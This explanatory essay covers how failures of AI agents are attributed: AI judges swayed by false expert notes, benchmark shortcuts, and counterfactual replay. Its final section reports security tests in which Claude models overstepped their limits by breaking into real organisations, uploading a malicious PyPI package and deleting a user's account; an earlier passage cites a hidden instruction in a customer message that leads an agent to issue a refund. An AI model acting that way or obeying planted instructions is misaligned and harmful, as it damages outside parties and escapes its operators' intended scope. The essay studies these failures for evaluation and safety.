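Such labels need a format that distinguishes several faults from several opinions about which step was at fault. *ASCon* (2026) allows an answer to contain more than one faulty agent, each with its own steps and types of failure. That suits a run like the one with four attempts, where everyone might agree that several things went wrong. For the team that started with code, the annotators would need to record two alternative answers. The fault is the first step if agents should search the web before writing code, and the later mistake if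 they don't need to.

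## A database migration and a false warning: what sways an AI judge besides the evidence

An agent has to move 200 customer records into a database, and an AI judge checks whether it succeeded. The judge queries the database, finds all 200 rows with the right values, and passes the run with a stated confidence of 0.99. The same model then judges the same run with one extra sentence in its prompt, a false claim that a domain expert has verified that the agent failed. It finds the same 200 rows but writes that it defers to the expert, and it fails the run with a stated confidence of 0.70.

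An expert's opinion is normally evidence, so the judge had a reason to become less certain, but not to reverse its verdict. Suppose the judge was 99% sure of success and experts are right 90% of the time, with errors independent of the judge's. The expert's disagreement then lowers the odds of success from 99:1 to 99:9, which is still about 92%. In this example, the judge should reverse its verdict only if experts are right more than 99% of the time.

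Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, distinguish such a bias from an ordinary error, which a judge makes when it lacks the knowledge or reasoning to assess the work. A judge is biased when something irrelevant to the quality of the work systematically shifts its verdict, so one can test for bias by changing only that thing and checking whether the verdict shifts.

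### How often a false note overturns a correct verdict

The migration example comes from one such test, *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026). It gave four agentic judges about 980 runs from five sets of tasks, which involved databases, files, web research, terminal commands and software bugs. Automatic checks supplied the right answers. Each judge assessed each run three times, and the majority counted as its verdict. It then did the same with an added note from an "expert" that contradicted that verdict.

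| Judge | Correct verdicts overturned | Accuracy without notes | Accuracy with false notes only | Accuracy with a contradicting note on every run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 287 of 747 (38%) | 76.3% | 47.0% | 62.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78 of 731 (11%) | 74.7% | 66.8% | 75.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 169 of 707 (24%) | 72.1% | 54.9% | 67.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 196 of 691 (28%) | 70.5% | 50.5% | 62.8% |

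Opus 4.7 was the most accurate judge without notes and the least accurate with false notes. Anyone choosing a judge by an ordinary accuracy test would have picked it without seeing the problem. The last column is less severe because a note that always contradicts the judge is right whenever the judge was wrong. Those notes were still right only about a quarter of the time, and a real reviewer would hopefully do better.

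The confident expert's note overturned 31% of correct verdicts on average, but the share varied widely between tasks, from 3% for Sonnet 4.6 on software bugs to 77% for Qwen3-235B on databases (36 of 47 verdicts). A remark by someone who admitted to only skimming the run still overturned 11% on average.

False warnings usually overturned a larger share of correct verdicts than false reassurance did. In the web research tasks, the figures were 53% for false warnings and 14% for false reassurance. Only the software bugs showed the opposite pattern, with 21% for false warnings and 36% for false reassurance, perhaps because the agents' own passing tests are hard for a judge to dismiss.

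In a separate experiment, Sonnet 4.6 read failed runs and marked which types of error from a list each one contained. When a note listed every type as present and cited a domain expert, Sonnet 4.6 marked about 80% of the types it had previously left unmarked. The figure was 38% when the note cited another AI judge. It was 62% when the note used the word "definitely" and 22% when it used "possibly". There was no official answer for which types of error a run contained, so some of the extra marks may have been correct.

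### Why the judges give way

Three models compared each overturned verdict with the judge's original run. In 75% of the cases for Opus 4.7 and 67% for Sonnet 4.6, they found that the judge had investigated properly and reached the right conclusion before siding with the note. Opus 4.7 was one of the three models and broke ties, so it was partly diagnosing its own mistakes.

The smaller judges more often invented a reason or stopped looking too soon. In one case, an agent had to analyse a database of about 300,000 employees but made up 12 employees and analysed those instead. A judge without a note found this out after 30 tool calls and rated the task 25% complete. A judge whose note falsely said the agent had succeeded stopped after 11 calls and rated it 95% complete.

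Both Claude judges were slightly more likely to give way to the expert when they took more steps. Brown and colleagues conclude that telling such a judge to look harder won't help. But the correlations are weak (0.21 and 0.23), and the causation may be reversed, since a judge that finds evidence against the expert has more to reconcile, and harder runs take longer to check.

Brown and colleagues tested four remedies on Sonnet 4.6, which gave up 18% of its correct verdicts in this comparison. The best was a single instruction to distrust earlier reviews and decide from the evidence, which reduced that figure to 5%. It also reduced the share of *wrong* verdicts that a note corrected, from 30% to 12%. The instruction still seems worthwhile. If a judge is right 75% of the time and the note always contradicts it, the notes lower its accuracy by 0.75 × 18 − 0.25 × 30 = 6 points without the instruction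 and by less than 1 point with it. But Brown and colleagues wrote the instruction knowing what kind of hint to expect, so it may work less well elsewhere. None of the four remedies included the simple precaution of withholding the note until the judge had recorded a verdict.

Adding more judges doesn't necessarily help. Brown and colleagues already took the majority of three readings, and *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that majority voting is not a general solution because the judges' errors are not independent. Judges who all read the same warning are especially likely to make the same mistake.

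### Reviews that begin with a suspect

In a real incident, the people and agents involved often report what they saw and whom they suspect before anyone investigates. In *Audit Without Verification*, Arslan (2026) simulated this with a supply chain of six agents from different companies. In each faulty case, one of the first five steps introduced a defect, such as a missing record. Every agent filed a report, and those that noticed a problem could name the step where they thought it began. A separate model, the auditor, then read the reports and decided where the defect came from.

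When the agents ran on GPT-4.1 Mini and none of them had named the right step, the auditor found it in 4.1% of cases. Always accusing the same step would have achieved 31%. Arslan then deleted only the clause naming the suspected origin from each report, and accuracy rose to 45.2%. But where an agent had suspected the right step, the same deletion lowered accuracy from 70.5% to 55.7%.

Whether to remove suspicions therefore depends on how reliable they are:

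change in accuracy = P(wrong) × gain when wrong − P(right) × loss when right

When the agents ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, their suspicions were wrong in 27% of cases. Deleting the clause raised accuracy by 26.7 points in those cases and lowered it by 9.0 points in the rest, so overall accuracy barely changed. More capable auditors had the same problem. On the GPT-4.1 Mini reports with wrong suspicions, deleting the clause raised GPT-5's accuracy from 5.0% to 28.1% and Claude Sonnet 5's from 13.5% to 52.5%. In a second simulation, about software delivery, the deletion helped even more when the suspicion was wrong and did not clearly lower accuracy when it was right.

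The auditor rarely raised a suspicion of its own. It accused nobody in 7,996 cases where there was no defect and every agent stayed silent. When an agent raised a false alarm, the auditor named an innocent party in 34% or 63% of cases, depending on which model the agents used. In an earlier trial, the prompt stated that there was a defect, and the auditor agreed in most of the silent cases. Arslan reasonably treats that as obedience to the prompt. But a reviewer who asks an AI judge which step caused a failure similarly assumes that one of the steps did, and a prompt that allows "none of them" would be safer.

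Verdicts that blame no one or everyone seem particularly unstable. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) altered stories about moral conflicts and found that "no one at fault" changed in 54% of cases and "all at fault" in 51%. Verdicts against the narrator changed in 30% of cases, and those against the other person in 9%. Some alterations, such as having the narrator admit to a pattern of bad behaviour, arguably should change the verdict. Still, a single verdict is a poor basis for concluding that everyone shares the blame.

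### Knowing how it ended

An incident reviewer also knows the outcome. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey showed in 1988 that people judge a decision by how it turned out, even when chance determined the result. This is called outcome bias. Hindsight bias, which Baruch Fischhoff described in 1975, is the related tendency to think an outcome was more predictable than it was. Professional training doesn't prevent it. A 2016 study by Aileen Oeberst and Ingke Goeckenjan, summarised in Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight*, found hindsight bias in human judges' assessments of negligence, which depend on how foreseeable the harm was.

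An AI judge can reasonably use the outcome as evidence about causes, since a failed run is more likely to contain a mistake than a successful one. But the outcome shouldn't affect its judgment of whether a decision was reasonable, because whoever made the decision didn't know the outcome. Hindsight is therefore a greater danger when a judge assigns blame than when it identifies what caused a failure.

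*Exploring the psychology of GPT-4's Moral and Legal Reasoning* (Almeida, Nunes and colleagues, 2023) repeated psychology experiments on early language models. According to *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026), hindsight affected the models' judgments of legal responsibility much more than it affected people's. Those models are now several generations old.

In Nakayashiki's own experiment with 11 recent models, an agent always chose the more reliable of two tools, and chance determined whether the tool worked. A model then wrote a lesson from that run. A new session of the same model read the lesson and chose a tool for the next run, with both tools' long-run success rates in view. It picked the less reliable tool 11.6% of the time after a lesson from a failure, but only 0.4% of the time after a lesson from a success.

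Some of these choices were defensible, since a recent failure can mean that a tool is broken. The effect shrank from 18 points to 4 when the log included a statement that failures were independent. Five of the 11 models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, showed at most a small effect.

The models were writing advice rather than verdicts, but after a failure their prompt asked for ways to recover. Like a typical incident review, this suggests that something needs fixing. Nakayashiki also tried a neutral prompt that was the same after success and failure and let the model say that nothing needed to change. With the lessons from that prompt, the new session picked the worse tool only 3.1% of the time after a failure.

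### Judging one's own work

An AI judge may also be lenient towards an agent built on the same model. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) called this tendency "self-enhancement bias" and found that some judges favoured certain models more than people did. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) advised against using a model to evaluate itself. Both papers concern the quality of answers, not the causes of failures. The bias also doesn't always appear. In *Can LLMs Synthesize Court-Ready Statistical Evidence?* (2026), GPT-5-mini graded its own reports slightly more strictly overall than human evaluators did.

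The note swayed Sonnet 4.6 less often than Opus 4.7 on the software bug and terminal command tasks. Brown and colleagues suggest that Sonnet may have been favouring its own work, since it had produced the runs they used for those tasks. But the note also swayed Sonnet less often on the other three sets of tasks, so it may simply be harder to sway.

Arslan found a similar pattern with a different cause. Agents were much worse at tracing a defect to their own company than to another because of their position in the chain, though it looked like self-protection. An agent at the step where a defect enters sees it in the incoming material and so blames someone earlier, whichever company owns the steps.

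Telling a model that it was the agent can change its verdict. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment*, gave models 200 descriptions of failures that could be either the agent's fault or the result of circumstances. Each model judged every failure twice, once as the agent and once as an outside reviewer. GPT-5.1 gave different answers in the two roles for 26 of the 100 failures involving two agents. In 23 of those cases, it blamed circumstances when it was the agent and blamed the agent when it was the reviewer. It did the opposite in the other 3. Random variation would have produced similar numbers in both directions. An agent's account of its own failure is therefore likely to be too lenient, though in cases this ambiguous the reviewer may equally be too harsh.

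### Benchmarks that give the answer away

A judge can also learn to rely on irrelevant cues because a benchmark rewards it for doing so. The inserted errors in Who&When Pro were an obvious suspect. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, examined that benchmark and two others with four tests:

- **Input restriction:** Can a simple program find the labelled step or agent from only part of the run, such as the text of one step?
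- **Cue following:** If the researchers move a cue but leave the error where it is, does the judge's answer change?
- **Residual accuracy:** How often is the judge right when the simple program is wrong?
- **Aggregation:** Do two methods keep their ranking if the mix of failures or the scoring changes?

Who&When Pro inserts an error by adding an instruction to the agent's prompt at one step and then letting the run continue. In one run, ALFAgent, which plays a text game set in a house, has to put a book on a sofa. At the faulty step, it reasons that it has already found the book. To catch the error, a judge should have to compare that claim with earlier steps, where the agent searched drawers without finding the book.

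Xu and Gao trained a simple classifier that scores the words of each step separately, so it can't compare steps. It found the error in all 311 ALFAgent runs and in 95% of 3,276 runs from another system, smolagents. GPT-4.1 found it in only 59% of the ALFAgent runs. Words such as "already", "so" and "now" were among the strongest signs of an error in ALFAgent. Xu and Gao could not tell whether these words are traces of inserting the errors, or whether the wording of the faulty steps makes the mistakes so plain that no comparison is necessary.

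ALFAgent's runs contain another cue. The agent's written reasoning stops right after the inserted error, so the last step with any reasoning is the faulty one in 310 of 311 runs. Xu and Gao trained two small models on the labels, twice each, and all four judges scored at least 99.7%. When the researchers added plausible reasoning to the later steps, the smaller model's accuracy fell by 98 and 99 points in its two versions, and the larger one's by 36 and 31. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which had no such training, lost 4 and 9 points. The word classifier also lost 9 points, even though it doesn't use where the reasoning stops, so the extra text itself probably lowered accuracy somewhat.

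GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 mostly ignored the cue, so the fault here was in the benchmark, where a high score doesn't show whether a judge compared the steps. The specially trained judges also had a fault, which earned them near-perfect scores on the benchmark. In the experiment with the expert's note, by contrast, the tasks had sound answers, but no one would have noticed the judges' bias without the note.

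Some errors in AFTraj were inserted and others occurred naturally. GPT-4.1 and a classifier that reads one turn at a time each found 82 of the 163 errors, but they had only 36 in common. The classifier did better on inserted errors (66% against 48%), and GPT-4.1 did much better on natural ones (55% against 20%). They tied only because about two-thirds of the errors were inserted. These results favor GPT-4.1 for judging real failures, although the two groups of errors also differ in subject, as all the coding errors were inserted.

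In Aegis, the judge has to name every faulty agent in a conversation. Simply blaming all of them scored 49.2% on the main measure, while GPT-4.1 scored 50.0%. The measure, micro-F1, is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of accusations that are correct) and recall (the share of faulty agents named):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Blaming everyone had a precision of 38%, but its recall of 70% offset this. (The recall would have been 100% if all the names in the labels had matched those in the conversations.) When a judge had to name exactly the right set of agents, GPT-4.1 was correct in 20.7% of conversations, and blaming everyone was correct in 1.5%. The stricter measure is more informative for incident review, because blaming everyone is unhelpful and unfair to agents that did nothing wrong.

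### Always blaming the last step

An even simpler shortcut is to ignore what happened in the run and always pick the step at a fixed position. Xu and Gao found that in Who&When Pro's text runs, picking either the last or the next-to-last step, whichever worked better for that system, was right 51% of the time.

Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, studied agents that serve simulated airline and retail customers. On three sets of failed runs, always naming the last step as the point of failure was right 67%, 88% and 96% of the time, and none of the judges they tested did as well. This guess did well because of how they labelled the runs. Most of these agents failed by giving up, often by handing the customer over to a human, and no single action had made success impossible. In such cases, their convention was to label the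 point where the agent gave up, which is usually at or near the end.

A judge that looks for an earlier cause will give answers that conflict with that convention. When the researchers explained the convention to Mistral-Small-24B, the model's accuracy on one set rose from 41% to 85%. Much of its apparent weakness therefore came from using a different definition of the decisive step, just as Who&When and TraceElephant define that step differently.

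The shortcut of always picking the same position doesn't work everywhere. On Who&When, picking the last step was right in 12% of the long logs, and picking the first was right in 16% of the short ones. The best published systems reach 28% on the long logs and 52% on the short ones, so they must be using some of the logs' content. Naagarajan and Streif recommend reporting how far a judge's accuracy exceeds that of the best fixed position, rather than its accuracy alone.

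They also checked by computer whether any single action had made success impossible. For one of the agents, only 66 of 596 failures contained such an action. In failures with a confirmed decisive step, always picking the last step did little better than chance at identifying it.

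## Replaying a failed run from the blamed step

When a judge names step 40 as the cause of a failure, it implies that changing that step would have saved the run. The annotators of Who&When had to decide whether this was true without testing it, as do most AI judges. Researchers can sometimes test it with a counterfactual replay, in which they restore the run to its state before the step, change the step, and let the agent continue.

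Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *VERSE*, prove that rereading a log can't replace such a test. Suppose a tool call failed, either because of a timeout or because the agent sent the wrong arguments. Let λ be the probability of a timeout before anyone looks at the evidence. Let β₀ measure how similar the evidence would look in the two cases, from 0 (it gives the cause away) to 1 (it looks the same either way). If a judge only re-analyses that evidence, its probability of choosing the wrong repair is at least

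λ(1 − λ)β₀²

With λ = 0.5 and β₀ = 0.8, that is 16%, however carefully the judge reads. Running a check adds new evidence. If three checks each have an overlap of 0.5 on the same scale, the best possible judge errs at most ½ × 0.8 × 0.5³ = 5% of the time. Nobody knows β₀ for real logs, but actual judges do much worse than ideal ones. In a test with inserted errors, a model reading the logs named the faulty step or one next to it only 57.3% of the time.

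### One action and five continuations

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) uses replay to score the judges. A judge reads a run, knowing that it failed but not why, and names one step and one action that the agent should have taken there.

1. A program restores the state before that step by repeating all the earlier actions, and checks that every result matches the record exactly.
2. It carries out the judge's action instead of the original one and shows the agent the result.
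3. The same agent continues on its own until it declares the task finished or runs out of steps. The program does this five times, because the agent may act differently each time.
4. The program does the same with the agent's *original* action at that step, again five times.

The replay of the original action is a placebo. Agents behave partly at random, so a failed run may succeed on a second try without any correction. The score, called causal repair, subtracts that success:

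ρ̂(t, a′) = (1/k) Σ Yⱼ(t, a′) − (1/k) Σ Yⱼ(t, aₜ)

Here t is the step, a′ is the judge's action and aₜ is the original one. Yⱼ is 1 if continuation j succeeds and 0 if it fails, and k is 5. The judge can't send the agent advice, because the program discards or shortens any free text in the action.

In one of the failed runs, an agent worked for an online shop, and a customer had asked for compensation for late deliveries. The agent issued several refunds, emailed the customer at step 43 and finished at step 44. The only fault that the automatic check found was a missing or incomplete email. The judges proposed quite different corrections:

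| Judge | Correction | Successes with it | Successes with the original action | Causal repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | Send a different email at step 43 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +80 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Look up an order at step 34 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +60 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Look up another order at step 34 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +20 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Refund €12.26 instead of €2.66 at step 42 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −60 |

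Grok's score is 5/5 − 1/5 = 0.8, or 80 points. Gemini's correction did harm. The check had found nothing wrong with the refunds, so €2.66 was the right amount and changing it introduced an error. With the original refund, the agent completed the task in three of the five continuations.

Five continuations give only a rough estimate for a single run. An agent with a 30% chance of success will fail all five about 17% of the time and succeed in three or more about 16% of the time. These errors mostly cancel out in an average over many runs, but someone investigating one incident would need many more continuations.

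### The back office and its traps

The simulated back office contains customers, orders, refunds, internal documents, support tickets and the stock of three warehouses. The tasks concern late deliveries, product recalls and damaged goods, and each contains traps. In the late-delivery tasks, for example, an internal memo with an unremarkable title changes the promised delivery dates for the period of a strike. An agent that doesn't open the memo will use the wrong dates to decide which orders were late. The automatic check compares the final state of the system with the correct state, down to the cent.

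Failing to open the memo is an omission, so it doesn't appear in any recorded step. A judge can still repair the run by replacing some later action with one that opens the memo.

Canale and Soulis wanted to exclude failures that were just bad luck. They had small models make 792 attempts at the tasks, and 124 ended in a clear failure. They then gave the same model two more tries at each failed task. In 78 cases, the model failed at least two of its three attempts. They replayed each of these 78 runs five times from its first irreversible action, without changing anything, and kept the 62 that succeeded in at most one replay. These runs average 66 steps, and one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, produced 41 of them.

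The placebo is still necessary after this selection because the selection tested only one step of each run. When Canale and Soulis replayed the original action from a random step, the agents succeeded 27.7% of the time. Without the placebo, a judge that proposed no change would seem to have repaired more than a quarter of the failures.

The selection also excludes an agent's one-off mistakes, so the results don't apply to them. Qwen 3.8 Flash, a stronger agent, made 210 attempts at late-delivery tasks, and only three of its failures were repeatable in this sense. When the researchers replayed those three runs without changes, the replays succeeded 60% to 80% of the time. If better agents fail mainly by accident, replaying their runs will less often reveal a step whose correction makes a clear difference.

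### What 13 models could repair

Of the 13 judges, Grok 4.7 scored highest, with an average causal repair of +51.3 points (95% interval +40 to +63), and Claude Haiku 5.5 scored lowest, with +32.3. None of the 78 pairwise differences between models was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons, so the order of the models is not reliable. The Claude models ran below their highest reasoning setting because of a limit on output length, and Claude Haiku 5.5 rose to +47.4 at its highest setting.

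Verdicts on individual runs are even less stable than the averages. GPT-6 Luna judged all 62 runs twice with the same prompt and chose the same step in 74% of them. Its causal repair for each run differed by an average of 21 points between the two passes.

For five of the failures, no model produced a repair in any continuation. Canale and Soulis suggest that some failures combine several independent mistakes, which one action can't correct. This explanation fits the judges' average causal repair, which was +13.4 in the 13 runs whose final state contained at least three kinds of error and +73.5 in the 12 runs that lacked only a refund and a proper email. But the five failures may still have repairs that the 13 models missed.

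Always naming the last step, which did well in the tests of Naagarajan and Streif, is much less effective here. When Canale and Soulis made GPT-6.1 Sol act at the last step of every run but let it choose the action, its score dropped from +45.2 to +28.1. The score is still well above zero because an agent's last step is usually to declare the task finished, and a judge can replace that with a refund or email the agent forgot. When judges chose the last step themselves, 90% of the continuations succeeded. However, the last step is too late to prevent a wrong refund.

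Replay also ranks the judges differently than scoring by labels would. If the label for each run were the step that most of the other judges chose, GPT-6 Astra would come first, with 87% agreement, but it came eighth in causal repair. Canale and Soulis conclude that agreeing on where a run went wrong is different from being able to repair it. This is plausible, but their ranking is too unreliable to show it clearly. Agreement was still a useful sign, since corrections at the most popular step had an average causal repair of +48.1, compared with +30.5 elsewhere.

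### Judging before the outcome is known

All of these judges knew the run had failed. In a second experiment, Canale and Soulis had five models supervise runs without knowing how they would end. Before every refund, cancellation, email, stock change or declaration that the task was finished, the supervisor saw the run so far and the action the agent was about to take. It could let the action go ahead or replace it, but could intervene only once per run. The researchers mixed 25 successful runs with the 62 failures and deducted five points for each intervention.

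Gemini 3.8 Flash (+29.1) and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (+27.5) did best, and the difference between them is not significant. GPT-6.1 Sol came last with +18.1. Four of the supervisors had also judged the same 62 failures afterwards, so the two abilities can be compared directly (here without the deduction for interventions):

| Causal repair on the 62 failures | After the fact | Live | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
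| GPT-6.1 Sol | +45.2 | +30.6 | −14.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +37.1 | +32.9 | −4.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +47.1 | +45.5 | −1.6 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +32.3 | +35.5 | +3.2 |

Only GPT-6.1 Sol's difference is significant (p = 0.002). It prevented the fewest failures, although it was among the best at explaining them. It noticed the danger, intervening in all 62 failing runs and in only three of the 25 successful ones, but it often intervened too early. In 40% of the failing runs, it acted before the step that it blamed when it later saw the whole run. In 81% of its interventions, compared with 41–48% for the other supervisors, it made the agent read something rather than correcting the action in question. The agent could then make the same mistake later, when the supervisor had no intervention left.

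Three of the four models did about as well live as they did afterwards, so a gap like this may be uncommon. GPT-6.1 Sol wrote only about 1,000 tokens per decision, while the two best supervisors wrote about 6,000 and 9,000, so it might have done better with more reasoning.

The result matters for blame because incident reviewers often ask whether a supervisor should have stopped an agent. Identifying the fatal step afterwards doesn't show that the supervisor could have recognised it at the time. A fairer test would show other supervisors the record only up to that step, mixed with similar records from runs that went well, and count how many supervisors would have intervened.

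### Earlier methods and the part played by luck

In *AgenTracer*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used replay to label failed runs automatically. A model that knows the correct answer starts at the beginning of the run and proposes a small correction at each step, after which the rest of the run is replayed. The first step whose correction leads to success is labelled the decisive step. The researchers also inserted errors into successful runs, and used more than 2,000 labelled runs to train a small judge.

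This method has no control reruns to measure how often a run succeeds by luck, which biases it towards blaming early steps. If every rerun has a 5% chance of succeeding by luck, the search will wrongly stop at one of the first ten steps 40% of the time. The corrections also rely on an answer that the agent didn't have, so they show that a better-informed agent could have succeeded, not that this agent should have known better.

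Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalFlow*, try three corrections at each step and hold the step responsible if any of them works. Trying three also makes it more likely that one will work by chance. They report repairing 555 of 1,299 failures (42.7%), but for 354 of those repairs, a model only predicted that the corrected run would succeed. The researchers re-ran the corrected steps only for the programming tasks.

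*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) has the same model choose again at a given step many times, with no proposed correction, and measures how often the run still ends badly. Suppose a customer's message contains a hidden instruction to issue a full refund, and a support agent reads it, decides to obey and issues the refund. A new choice at the decision step may prevent the refund, but once the agent has decided, a new choice at the next step rarely will.

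Choosing again at an early step means choosing again at every later step too, so even irrelevant early steps seem to matter. Shah therefore selects the *latest* step at which choosing again still clearly changes the outcome, and calls it the point of commitment. AgenTracer selects the *earliest* step whose correction works, so it can blame a step near the start of a run when Shah's method blames one near the end. Shah also proposes a way to divide credit among interacting steps, but has validated the method only on small artificial examples with known answers.

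Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) ask in *Repair or Resample?* whether such methods repair failures or just succeed by chance on another attempt. Of 536 failed runs, the best method that restarted the whole task succeeded on 6.9%, with up to three attempts per run. A single correction at a suspicious step, with everything before it unchanged, succeeded on 20.2%.

Luck matters much more in some systems than in others. In *MASIF*, Huang, Narechania and Sinha (2026) replayed unchanged steps from failed runs in seven combinations of agent team and task. Between 1% and 42.1% of the runs then succeeded, with the highest rate for a team built with the AG2 framework on mathematics problems from GSMPlus. Ma and colleagues had reported that DoVer, which edits a suspicious message or plan and continues the run, recovered 49% of failures on the same framework and problem set. The two studies used different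 runs, but many of DoVer's recoveries there might have happened without the edit. In four of the other combinations, the success rate was 23 to 46 percentage points higher when a faulty step was corrected than when it was replayed unchanged.

Successful runs can depend on luck too. When Huang and colleagues replayed unchanged steps from successful runs of Magentic-One, only 37% succeeded again. So two runs can contain the same step and end differently, and a judge that sees only the failed run may blame a step that usually leads to success.

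### Whether the restored state is really the same

In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) propose that anyone who blames an agent's failure on something in its history should restore the agent's state at that point, change only the part in question, and let the agent continue. Otherwise, they should use a method that others have checked against such tests. Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that a judge that only reads a finished log can't tell what caused the failure from what merely accompanied it. Methods described as "counterfactual" often don't run the test either. For instance, Liao and colleagues call the last stage of their method counterfactual verification, but in that stage a model only reasons about whether a correction would have worked.

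The test requires some care when an error has changed the agent's environment as well as the record. If someone removed the coding agent's command from the record but left the customer table deleted, the agent would face a situation that could never have arisen.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp also want researchers to measure whether the restored state matches the original, and their experiment shows why. They ran a fixed program in place of the agent in a simulated environment where tools sometimes fail at random. They saved 24 states, restored each one, and compared what followed with the live run. The restored copies of each state agreed with one another in all 24 cases, but they differed from the live run in 9 cases when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time.

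The saved states had identical digital fingerprints, but they did not include the live run's position in the fixed sequence from which a computer takes its "random" numbers. The same tool could therefore work in the live run and fail in the copies. Once the researchers restored that position, all 24 copies matched the live run.

Comparing the copies with one another would not have revealed this problem. The final grade never changed, so comparing final results would not have revealed it either, and the experiment doesn't show that such differences lead to wrong verdicts. Wrong verdicts may be more likely with a real agent, which might change its plan when a tool fails.

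Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, tested 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. With the original settings, 42 runs replayed with the same printed output, database changes and test results. Resetting the random number generator before every step raised that to 68. Most of the difference was harmless text, such as the expiry times of login tokens. When only the database changes and test results had to match, 66 runs matched with the original settings and 70 with the resets.

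But states can differ in ways that none of these checks detect. Two replays of one run passed them all but behaved differently when the researchers continued each with the same short program. After a logout, an earlier login could still be used to edit a playlist in one replay but not in the other.

These difficulties affect which runs researchers can study. With the original settings, Liu and Lu could replay all 41 runs with at most one login, but none of the 20 runs that used several apps. For agents that operate a computer through its screen, replay can fail because a window opens slightly earlier or later than before. *Lost in Recovery* (2026) retried such replays and left out runs whose replays still failed. The remaining runs may be simpler than those that most need an explanation.

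### What a successful replay shows

Replaying a run with a correction actually performs a but-for test, so it also misses redundant causes. If two agents each send a third agent a wrong number, and either number alone would make the answer wrong, the run still fails when only one is corrected.

Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Localizing Emergent Failures in Agentic AI*, tested such cases with inserted errors. Replaying one correction at a time identified none of the 30 cases in which both messages needed correcting. Also trying pairs of corrections solved all 30, but a run of 66 steps has 2,145 pairs. The researchers cut the number of replays by about half using a map of which messages depended on which. When they hid 10% of the connections in that map, the method found the complete answer in only 55% of cases.

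Sometimes any one of several corrections may be enough to repair a run. In an example from Canale and Soulis, an agent skips the refund policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. A judge can repair the run by making the agent either read the policy or issue the right amount, and either correction earns full credit. Canale and Soulis say that a useful intervention need not be the root cause. The definition of the decisive step would select step 5 because it came earlier, but the replay alone gives no reason to choose it over step 40.

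In some failures that judges can repair, the agent gave up without taking any action that made success impossible. Naagarajan and Streif found such an action in nearly 40% of the failures in their airline tasks but only about 2% of the failures in their retail tasks.

Replay could settle some of the dispute over the deleted customer table. If the engineers had a copy of the database from before the loss, they could give the coding agent a more precise instruction and see how often it still wrote the dangerous command. Their complaint about the planner would be weak if the agent almost always did, but if it never did, the instruction would have made a difference. Changing the command or the approval would also have prevented the loss, though, and replay can't show whether the planner, the coding agent or the operator had a duty to act differently, or whether it was reasonable to expect the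 operator to notice the problem.

Replay also can't test the operator the way it tests the agents. A model can be restored to an earlier state and its decision rerun a hundred times, but the operator will remember the incident. Investigators could instead ask other operators to review the same command among hundreds of harmless ones, which would show how often people in that position notice the danger.

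Many real incidents also involve events that no one can undo, such as a customer reading an email or an outside company reacting to an intrusion. Shah's method leaves out tools with real side effects for this reason. Investigators can copy the systems involved and simulate the outside parties, but the verdict then depends on how accurately they guess what those parties would have done.

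## Security tests that reached real systems: dividing responsibility between model and test set-up

Investigators have used replay to work out who was at fault for a real harm. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations during security tests. In September, it added a fourth case and published a longer analysis, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. In each test, the model had to break into a machine belonging to an invented company and retrieve hidden text. According to the prompt, the model had no internet access, but the test machines were connected to the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) traces the open connection to a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm that built the tests.

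The incidents involved four models:

- **Claude Mythos 5** uploaded a malicious software package to PyPI, a public repository for the Python programming language. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- **Claude Opus 4.7** couldn't find the hidden text on its intended target, so it attacked a real company with nearly the same name. It did this in four separate runs, and in the worst of them it downloaded user data and deleted a user's account.
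- **An internal research model** lost its target when the machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. It went looking for the target, broke into an unrelated company's system, and stopped after recognising the company's name.
- **An early version of Claude Opus 4.6** accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to end the task, but the command for doing so didn't work. It tried to give up seven more times, but it also broke into an outside system and read one person's personal information.

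### The events behind one upload

The Mythos 5 incident is the best documented because Anthropic published the transcript. This table lists the contributing events roughly in order. Anthropic doesn't classify them this way, and some of the entries are debatable.

| Event | Unusual? | Broke a rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic trains Mythos 5 without some exercises that reward a model for accepting failure | Unclear | No |
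| The test machines have a live internet connection | Yes | Yes, the test was meant to be sealed off |
| Nobody checks the connection or watches the logs live | Probably not | No explicit rule |
| The prompt denies internet access and sets no limits on where to look | No | No, but the denial was false |
| Anthropic runs the model without its usual cyber safeguards | No, this is standard in such tests | No |
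| Mythos 5 finds credentials inside the test and reaches the internet (action 30) | No, the exercise rewards finding openings | No |
| It plans the upload, notes that this would be wrong on the real internet, and concludes that the internet is simulated (actions 60–82) | Yes | No explicit rule |
| It publishes the package (around action 1,400) | Yes | Yes |
| A security company's scanner installs the package and exposes its own credentials | Only the exposure | Perhaps the company's own rules |
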